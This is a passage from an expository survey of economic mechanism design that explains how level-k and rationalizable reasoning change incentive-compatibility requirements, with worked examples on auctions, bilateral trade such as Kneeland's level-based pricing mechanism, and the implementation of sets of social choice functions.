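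The result compares only functions that the planner fully implements. Many familiar auction formats don't implement one, so they may earn different amounts from real bidders. De Clippel and colleagues describe work by Crawford and three co-authors in which a seller could sometimes earn more from a first-price auction than the highest equilibrium revenue, if the chance of facing two level-1 bidders was high enough. This doesn't contradict the result, because the outcome of such an auction can depend on the bidders' levels.

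### Asking only for partial implementation

A planner might respond by giving up uniqueness and trying to persuade people to play a solution of the mechanism that yields the function she wants. Under level-k reasoning and rationalizability, some solutions yield functions that aren't BIC, so partial implementation seems like an easy way to avoid the BIC requirement.

The two-by-three mechanism has such a solution, the one that gives b when Row's type is 1 and c when it is −1. In this solution Column never sends L, but Row's type 1 sends U only because she thinks he will probably send L, which would give her a.

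Now suppose Row knows which function the planner intends. This function never gives outcome a, and it gives c whenever Row sends D, so she can infer that Column won't send L. But then D is better for type 1, and the solution the planner was counting on disappears, because it relied on Row's hoping for a.

Rubbini generalizes this. The planner announces a mechanism $\gamma$ and a message $m$, such as a recommendation to play certain strategies. The message can rule out solutions but can't create new ones, so $\mathrm{Sol}(\gamma,m)\subseteq\mathrm{Sol}(\gamma)$. Partial implementation then means that every remaining solution yields $f$. The proof of Theorem 1 applies unchanged to this smaller set, so $f$ is BIC if each type has a remaining solution in which she wouldn't gain by acting as another type.

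Whether this condition holds depends on how people react to the message. If they ignore it, it eliminates no solutions, and the planner again faces the full implementation problem. If they expect one another to follow a recommended equilibrium, BIC holds as usual. In the case that corresponds to the example, agents know how the planner ranks social choice functions, and she clearly prefers one of the functions the mechanism can produce to all the others. Each agent then expects her own message and the others' messages to produce that function. Everyone predicts the outcome correctly, and BIC is necessary again.

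In bilateral trade, there may be many efficient functions that differ only in price, so a planner who cared only about efficiency would have no single favourite. Rubbini's example is a planner who also prefers a more equal division of the gains. If that makes one function best and the traders know it, she can't implement efficient voluntary trade even partially. Similarly, if bidders know that an auctioneer wants to take the winner's full value, they will prefer to understate their values.

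The argument depends on what people know about the planner. It is convincing when the planner is a government that has to carry out a published law, or a seller who obviously wants revenue. It is less convincing if the planner's aims are private or if she would be satisfied with any of several functions. How much people infer about a designer's intentions needs to be tested in experiments. Rubbini was still presenting this work in May 2025.

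Secrecy, however, weakens the usual defense of partial implementation, which is that the planner can recommend a solution or that one solution stands out. Either of these would tend to reveal what she wants. If she keeps quiet so that Row will go on hoping for a, she has no particular reason to expect the solution she likes. Fourteen of the mechanism's 18 rationalizable solutions give some other function.

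## When solutions may differ: implementing a set of social choice functions

A planner who wants two people to make every worthwhile trade may not care about the price. No single social choice function then describes her goal. She has a social choice set $F$, with one member for each acceptable way of setting prices. A mechanism $\gamma$ fully implements $F$ if it has at least one solution and

$$\{g\circ\sigma:\sigma\in\mathrm{Sol}(\gamma)\}=F.$$

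Every solution must induce a member of $F$, and every member must come from some solution. If $F$ contains only one function, this is the uniqueness requirement again.

A weaker requirement is that every induced function lie in $F$. A mechanism satisfies this requirement whenever it fully implements some nonempty subset of $F$, so it is enough for the planner to implement a single member. The exact version also requires her to make every other member possible, including any she would rather leave out.

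Rubbini, de Clippel and colleagues, and Kunimoto and colleagues (in *Rationalizable Incentives*) use the exact version. An earlier paper by Kunimoto and colleagues, from 2020, defines both versions. Kneeland uses the weaker version and relaxes it slightly, so that when a trader is indifferent between several messages, only one of them has to lead to acceptable outcomes.

### Different functions for different people

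The double auction fully implements a set of four social choice functions if traders may be at level 1 or 2 and those who expect no trade name their own values. Each of the four solutions induces a different function, and de Clippel and colleagues point out that none of these functions is BIC.

Incentive constraints still matter, but different functions in the set satisfy them for buyers and for sellers. When a level-2 buyer meets a level-1 seller, the buyer is right about the seller's strategy, so the resulting function satisfies the BIC inequalities for all buyers. It does not satisfy them for sellers, who are wrong about the buyer. For example, a seller with a cost of 0.4 asks 0.6 and gains about 0.065 on average, but she would gain about 0.071 by asking as though her cost were 0.29. When a level-1 buyer meets a level-2 seller, the inequalities hold for sellers but not for buyers.

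With rational expectations, all agents expect the same solution, so one function has to satisfy all of them. When expectations can differ, the buyer can respond to one function in $F$ and the seller to another.

### What remains of incentive compatibility

By Rubbini's Theorem 3, if $\gamma$ fully implements $F$ and the solution concept satisfies WSC in $\gamma$, then for every agent $i$ and type $t_i$, $F$ must still contain a function $f^{i,t_i}$ that is BIC for that type.

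To prove it, take any type $t_i$. By WSC, there is a solution $\sigma$ in which she would not gain by acting as another of her types. Since $\gamma$ implements $F$, the function $g\circ\sigma$ belongs to $F$. Call it $f^{i,t_i}$. Substituting it into the WSC inequality gives, for every $t_i'$,

$$\sum_{t_{-i}}p_i(t_{-i}\mid t_i)\,u_i\big(f^{i,t_i}(t_i,t_{-i}),t\big)\ge\sum_{t_{-i}}p_i(t_{-i}\mid t_i)\,u_i\big(f^{i,t_i}(t_i',t_{-i}),t\big).$$

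Without uniqueness, $f^{i,t_i}$ may differ from type to type, so no single member of $F$ has to satisfy all the inequalities.

This argument uses only that $g\circ\sigma$ lies in $F$, so it also works under the weaker requirement. The converse needs the exact version. If $\gamma$ fully implements $F$ and, for every type, some member of $F$ is BIC for her, then that member must come from some solution, and WSC follows.

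If an agent's expectations don't depend on her type, as in level-k reasoning, the planner needs a stronger condition to hold, namely that a single function in $F$ is BIC for all of the agent's types (Rubbini's Theorem 5). Suppose all types of agent $i$ expect the strategies $e_i$, and let $\sigma_i$ be her best reply. By solution consistency, $(\sigma_i,e_i)$ is a solution, so it induces some $f^i\in F$. None of her types would do better against $e_i$ by sending another type's message, so $f^i$ is BIC for all of them. In the double auction, the buyer's $f^i$ is the function that results when she is at level 2 and the seller is at level 1.

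The proof needs only one shared expectation of this sort for each agent. Rationalizability usually provides one, because an agent's types may hold different expectations but don't have to. It doesn't in a mechanism like the one with tea and coffee, where any expectation shared by both types of Ines leaves one of them without a best reply.

Theorem 4 gives the condition under which every member of $F$ must be BIC. The condition, which Rubbini calls total weak solution consistency, is that in *every* solution, no type of any agent would gain by acting as another of her types. Each solution then satisfies all the inequalities, and so does the function it induces. Conversely, if a mechanism fully implements $F$ and every member of $F$ is BIC, the mechanism satisfies the condition.

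This condition is almost Bayesian Nash equilibrium, except that a type's message only has to be at least as good as the messages the agent's other types send, not every possible message. Few theories of mistaken expectations will satisfy this condition. When the set contains a single function, all solutions induce that function, so if one of them satisfies a type's inequality, they all do.

### A set with a member that nobody wants

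De Clippel and colleagues show with a two-person example that a set can contain a function that isn't BIC. The set is $\{f,f'\}$, where $f'$ is not BIC and truth-telling is strictly best under $f$. At every type profile $t$, both people prefer $f(t)$ to any outcome of $f'$.

Let $f$ be the auction for Ines and Tom, and let $f'$ be the rule that nobody gets the object and each buyer pays a fee, 2 for reporting 100 and 1 for reporting 40. A truthful buyer never loses money under $f$, so both buyers prefer $f$ to $f'$. The rule $f'$ isn't BIC, because a buyer with value 100 would report 40 to save 1.

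In the mechanism, each person reports a value and names one of the two functions. The planner applies $f'$ if both people name it and $f$ otherwise. The anchor is to report truthfully and name $f$.

A level-1 Ines expects Tom to name $f$, so she thinks $f$ will apply whatever she names. She tells the truth about her value and may name either function. A level-2 Ines names $f$ if she expects Tom to name $f'$, and may name either if she expects him to name $f$. The same reasoning applies at every higher level. Both may therefore name $f'$, whatever their levels, because each expects the other to name $f$.

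De Clippel and colleagues conclude that the mechanism implements exactly $\{f,f'\}$, but that is true only if each person names the same function whatever their type. Suppose Tom always names $f'$ and Ines names it only when her value is 100. The outcome then follows $f'$ when her value is 100 and $f$ when it is 40, so it matches neither function. This auction has eight such hybrids in pure strategies, and the planner would have to accept them too. The example still works, since $f'$ can occur and isn't BIC.

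But it gives a planner no reason to use such a mechanism. She could implement $f$ alone, which both people prefer, and that would satisfy the weaker demand. A set is useful to her when none of its members can be implemented alone.

### Efficient trade between level-k traders

Kneeland found such a case in bilateral trade. Suppose a buyer's value is 3 or 7 and a seller's cost is 2 or 6, with all four pairs equally likely. The planner wants them to trade unless the value is 3 and the cost is 6. Neither trader may lose money, and nobody else contributes money.

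No BIC function does this. Let $p$ be the price when the value is 7 and the cost is 2, $p_L$ the price for 3 and 2, and $p_H$ the price for 7 and 6. Since nobody may lose money, $p_L\le3$ and $p_H\ge6$. A buyer with value 7 must not gain by claiming 3:

$$(7-p)+(7-p_H)\ge 7-p_L,\quad\text{so}\quad p\le 7-p_H+p_L\le 4.$$

A seller with cost 2 must not gain by claiming 6:

$$(p-2)+(p_L-2)\ge p_H-2,\quad\text{so}\quad p\ge 2+p_H-p_L\ge 5.$$

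The buyer needs a price of at most 4 and the seller needs at least 5. Kneeland's solution is to let each of them expect the price they need. Traders report their level as well as their value or cost, and each also has a decoy message. The entries are prices, and a dash means no trade:

| Buyer's message | Seller: decoy | Seller: 2, level 1 | Seller: 2, level 2 | Seller: 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| decoy | 4.5 | 7 | 3 | – |
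| 7, level 1 | 2 | 4.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 7, level 2 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 3 | – | 3 | 3 | – |

The anchor is a uniformly random message. A level-1 buyer with value 7 expects to gain 1.625, 2.375, 2.125 and 2 from her four messages, in the table's order, so she reports "7, level 1". A level-2 buyer with value 7 thinks the seller is equally likely to send "2, level 1" or "6". Her expected gains are 0, 1.75, 2.5 and 2, so she reports "7, level 2". A buyer with value 3 reports 3 at either level. The seller's problem is symmetric.

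Nobody sends the decoys, but level-1 traders think that others might, and this affects which message is best for them.

All efficient trades take place. When the value is 7 and the cost is 2, the price is 4.5 if the traders are at the same level, 3 if only the buyer is at level 2, and 6 if only the seller is. A level-2 buyer expects to pay 3 when the seller's cost is 2, which meets her condition $p\le4$. A level-2 seller expects to receive 6 when the buyer's value is 7, which meets his condition $p\ge5$. If these two meet, they trade at 4.5, a worse price than either expected.

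Every best reply in this mechanism is unique, so the mechanism fully implements the set of three functions with $p$ equal to 3, 4.5 and 6, none of which is BIC.

Kneeland extends the construction to any finite lists of values and costs that meet three assumptions. First, the lowest value is at least the lowest cost and below the highest cost. Second, for any two values, some cost is above the lower value and at most the higher one, and the same holds with values and costs swapped. Third, all values and costs lie on one evenly spaced grid.

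If the buyer reports the higher level, the price is the seller's reported cost. If the seller reports the higher level, the price is the buyer's reported value. If they report the same level, the price is halfway between the reported cost and value. A trader above level 1 thinks the other is exactly one level below, so she expects the whole surplus from the trade. Her own report then affects only whether they trade, so she has no reason to misreport. Decoy messages with more extreme prices make level-1 traders report truthfully as well.

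The same mechanism works whatever traders believe about each other's values and costs, because a trader above level 1 would report truthfully even if she knew the other's type. This is a big advantage over mechanisms that the planner has to tailor to people's beliefs about types. The mechanism also works if a trader thinks the other could be at any of several lower levels.

The planner can't do without the anchor. Level-1 traders must believe that the other trader picks at random from a list the planner has padded with decoys, and everyone above level 1 must believe that the other is less sophisticated. Two traders who correctly foresaw each other's strategies could not trade efficiently on these terms, because no BIC function allows it. Level-2 traders who repeatedly expected 3 or 6 and got 4.5 would presumably change their expectations, so the result applies best to people who trade this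 way only once.

### Efficient trade without an anchor

Kunimoto and colleagues obtain a similar result for rationalizability, which doesn't need an anchor. In *Rationalizable Incentives*, the planner lists the acceptable outcomes $F(t)$ at each type profile $t$ and accepts every function that picks from these lists. Any hybrid of acceptable functions is therefore acceptable too.

Their necessary condition is setwise incentive compatibility. For every agent $i$ and every acceptable function $f'$, there must be an acceptable function $f$ such that, for all types $t_i$ and $t_i'$,

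$$\sum_{t_{-i}}p_i(t_{-i}\mid t_i)\,u_i\big(f(t_i,t_{-i}),t\big)\ge\sum_{t_{-i}}p_i(t_{-i}\mid t_i)\,u_i\big(f'(t_i',t_{-i}),t\big).$$

The left side has $f$ and the right side has $f'$. With only one acceptable function, this is BIC.

The proof combines strategies from different solutions. Let $\sigma'$ be a rationalizable solution that induces $f'$, and suppose every type of agent $i$ expects the others to play $\sigma'_{-i}$. If best replies to pure strategies exist (the weak best-response property), agent $i$ has a best reply $\sigma_i$ to $\sigma'_{-i}$. This reply is rationalizable, so $(\sigma_i,\sigma'_{-i})$ is a solution and induces some acceptable $f$. Type $t_i$ could have sent the message $\sigma'_i(t_i')$ instead and received $f'(t_i',\cdot)$, so she must find $f$ at least as good.

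If the lists are closed and bounded, each agent also has a favourite function $f_i$, which picks the outcome she likes best from every list. Setwise incentive compatibility then means that she likes telling the truth under $f_i$ at least as much as telling any lie under any acceptable function. In the trading problem, the buyer's favourite sets the price equal to the seller's cost, and the seller's favourite sets it equal to the buyer's value.

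For a sufficient condition, Kunimoto and colleagues strengthen this to setwise dominance. The comparison must hold whatever the others' types and reports are, and lying must be strictly worse. Their mechanism asks each person for a type, an acceptable function and a number from 0 to 1:

- If everyone names the same function, the planner applies it to the reported types.
- If they disagree, the person with the highest number below 1 chooses the function.
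- If there is a tie for the highest such number, or everyone names 1, the planner applies a fixed default.

Lying about one's type is never rationalizable, because a liar could instead tell the truth, name $f_i$ and choose a number so close to 1 that she would almost certainly get her favourite. But an agent can rationally name any acceptable function, because she may expect somebody else to name $f_i$ with a higher number. Everyone can expect this at once, so every acceptable function can result.

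Efficient trade doesn't quite satisfy setwise dominance, because some lies make no difference. If the price is the seller's cost, for example, a buyer who exaggerates her value slightly may get the same outcome. Kunimoto and colleagues therefore replace the outcome, with a small probability $\varepsilon$, by a lottery that punishes lies. In one version, a buyer who reports $r$ gets the object with probability $r$ and pays $r^2/2$. With value $v$, she expects to gain

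$$vr-\tfrac12r^2,$$

which is largest only at $r=v$. A similar lottery works for the seller.

The planner can get as close to efficient trade as she likes by choosing a small enough $\varepsilon$. But the buyer pays at least ½ in the seller's lottery whether or not she gets the object, so participation is only approximately voluntary.

Each person in the mechanism has a best reply to every belief that involves finitely many messages, but not to every belief. Like an ordinary integer game, the mechanism therefore has the weak best-response property but not the full one. To guarantee the full property, Kunimoto and colleagues also require that each person's favourite function not depend on the others' types. With three or more people, each then reports a type, an acceptable function and either 0 or 1. If everyone names the same function and reports 0, the planner applies that function. If only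 one person dissents, she gets her favourite. Otherwise the planner averages the favourites of those who reported 1, or of everyone if nobody did. Reporting one's true type, naming one's favourite function and reporting 1 is a best reply to any belief.

In bilateral trade, this guarantee has a serious drawback. A favourite function that ignores the other trader's type can't be close to efficient, so the planner has to add two functions to the acceptable set. In one, the buyer always gets the object for free, and in the other, she always gets it for 1. Kunimoto and colleagues consider this a small drawback, but it looks larger if one takes exact implementation seriously, because a seller with a cost of 1 may now have to give the object to a buyer who has no use for it.

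They apply the same approach to dividing goods in an exchange economy and to a public decision where one person has two separate pieces of private information. Jehiel and Moldovanu had shown that an efficient BIC function generally doesn't exist in the second setting. The planner avoids this problem by also accepting a rule close to the informed person's favourite.

### The parallel under complete information

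When everyone knows the state, implementing a single function in rationalizable strategies requires more than implementing it in Nash equilibrium, but for sets of outcomes it can require much less. In *Rationalizable Implementation of Correspondences*, Kunimoto and Serrano (2019) showed that a condition called uniform monotonicity is necessary and almost sufficient for rationalizable implementation of such sets.

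Let $L_i(a,\theta)$ be the set of outcomes that person $i$ likes no better than $a$ in state $\theta$. Maskin monotonicity applies to each acceptable outcome separately. If $a\in F(\theta)$ and $L_i(a,\theta)\subseteq L_i(a,\theta')$ for everyone, then $a$ must belong to $F(\theta')$. Uniform monotonicity requires all of $F(\theta)$ to lie in $F(\theta')$, but only if the inclusion above holds for everyone and for *every* $a\in F(\theta)$. The two conditions coincide when each state has one acceptable outcome.

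A small mechanism shows the difference. Kunimoto and colleagues use it in an example with private information, but it also works if both people know the state. Person 1 chooses the row and person 2 the column:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | a | a | b | c |
| **Row 2** | b | a | a | c |
| **Row 3** | a | b | a | c |
| **Row 4** | c | c | c | d |

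Person 1 always ranks the outcomes d, a, b, c, from best to worst. Person 2 ranks them d, b, c, a in the first state and d, c, a, b in the second.

In the first state, every message is a best reply to some message of the other person, so all messages are rationalizable and all four outcomes can occur. In the second state, column 4 is best for person 2 whatever person 1 does, so person 2 chooses it. Person 1, expecting this, chooses row 4, and the outcome is d. The mechanism therefore implements the rule that allows all four outcomes in the first state and only d in the second.

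No mechanism implements this rule in Nash equilibrium. Outcome a is last for person 2 in the first state and does not fall in anyone's ranking in the second, so Maskin monotonicity would require the planner to accept it there too. Under rationalizability, the fall of b in person 2's ranking is enough to rule out a. In the first state, person 2 uses columns 1 to 3 in the hope of getting b. In the second, person 2 prefers c to b, so that hope no longer justifies those columns, and neither a nor b is a rationalizable outcome.

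This example, too, is more useful for proving the result than for guiding policy. Both people rank d first in both states, so a planner who cared about their welfare could simply choose d.

### When every member gives the same reason to lie

A larger set doesn't help if every function in it fails BIC for the same person. Rubbini shows this for an auctioneer who wants the winner to pay the object's full value. A truthful buyer then gains nothing under any function in $F$. If buyers with lower values sometimes win, a buyer with a higher value would gain under every function by posing as one of them. No function in $F$ is BIC for her, so by Theorem 3 no mechanism implements $F$ under a solution concept that satisfies WSC.

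The auction for Ines and Tom stopped being BIC for the same reason when the winner had to pay her own value. The trade case was different because one member of $F$ suited the buyer and another suited the seller.

The auctioneer can avoid the problem by excluding buyers with low values. Suppose Tom wins every tie at 40. Ines never gets the object when she reports 40, so she gains nothing by claiming that value, even though the winner always pays the full value they report. The function that favours Tom in these ties is BIC for Ines, and the one that favours Ines is BIC for Tom. A set containing both passes the test of Theorem 3, although this doesn't prove that a suitable mechanism exists. Rubbini's result rules out full extraction only if every function in $F$ sometimes lets lower-value buyers win.

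### Not knowing which outcome will occur

As Kunimoto and colleagues point out, a planner who implements a set learns which acceptable outcomes might occur but gives up knowing which one will. She can't work out an average either, because $\mathrm{Sol}(\gamma)$ contains no probabilities.

The planner also can't keep the social choice function she likes best and drop the others from the set. In Kneeland's mechanism, two level-2 traders accept a price of 4.5 only because one expects 3 and the other expects 6. If the planner announced a fixed price of 4.5, the buyer with value 7 and the seller with cost 2 would both want to misreport. Under Bayesian Nash equilibrium, by contrast, each function in the set has to provide all the incentives without the others.

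This matters when someone cares about the differences between the members of $F$. A government that taxed the sale price in Kneeland's example could collect twice as much from one pair of traders as from another pair with the same value and cost. Kneeland notes that a designer who wanted to maximize expected revenue would need to know how common each level was, information that full implementation was supposed to make unnecessary. The traders may also object to a price that depends on how far ahead each of them thinks.

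It matters much less to a regulator who wants a radio licence to end up with the firm that can make the best use of it and has no view on what one firm pays another. Even she should check that she would accept the least attractive member of $F$ every time, because the theory doesn't imply that it will be rare.
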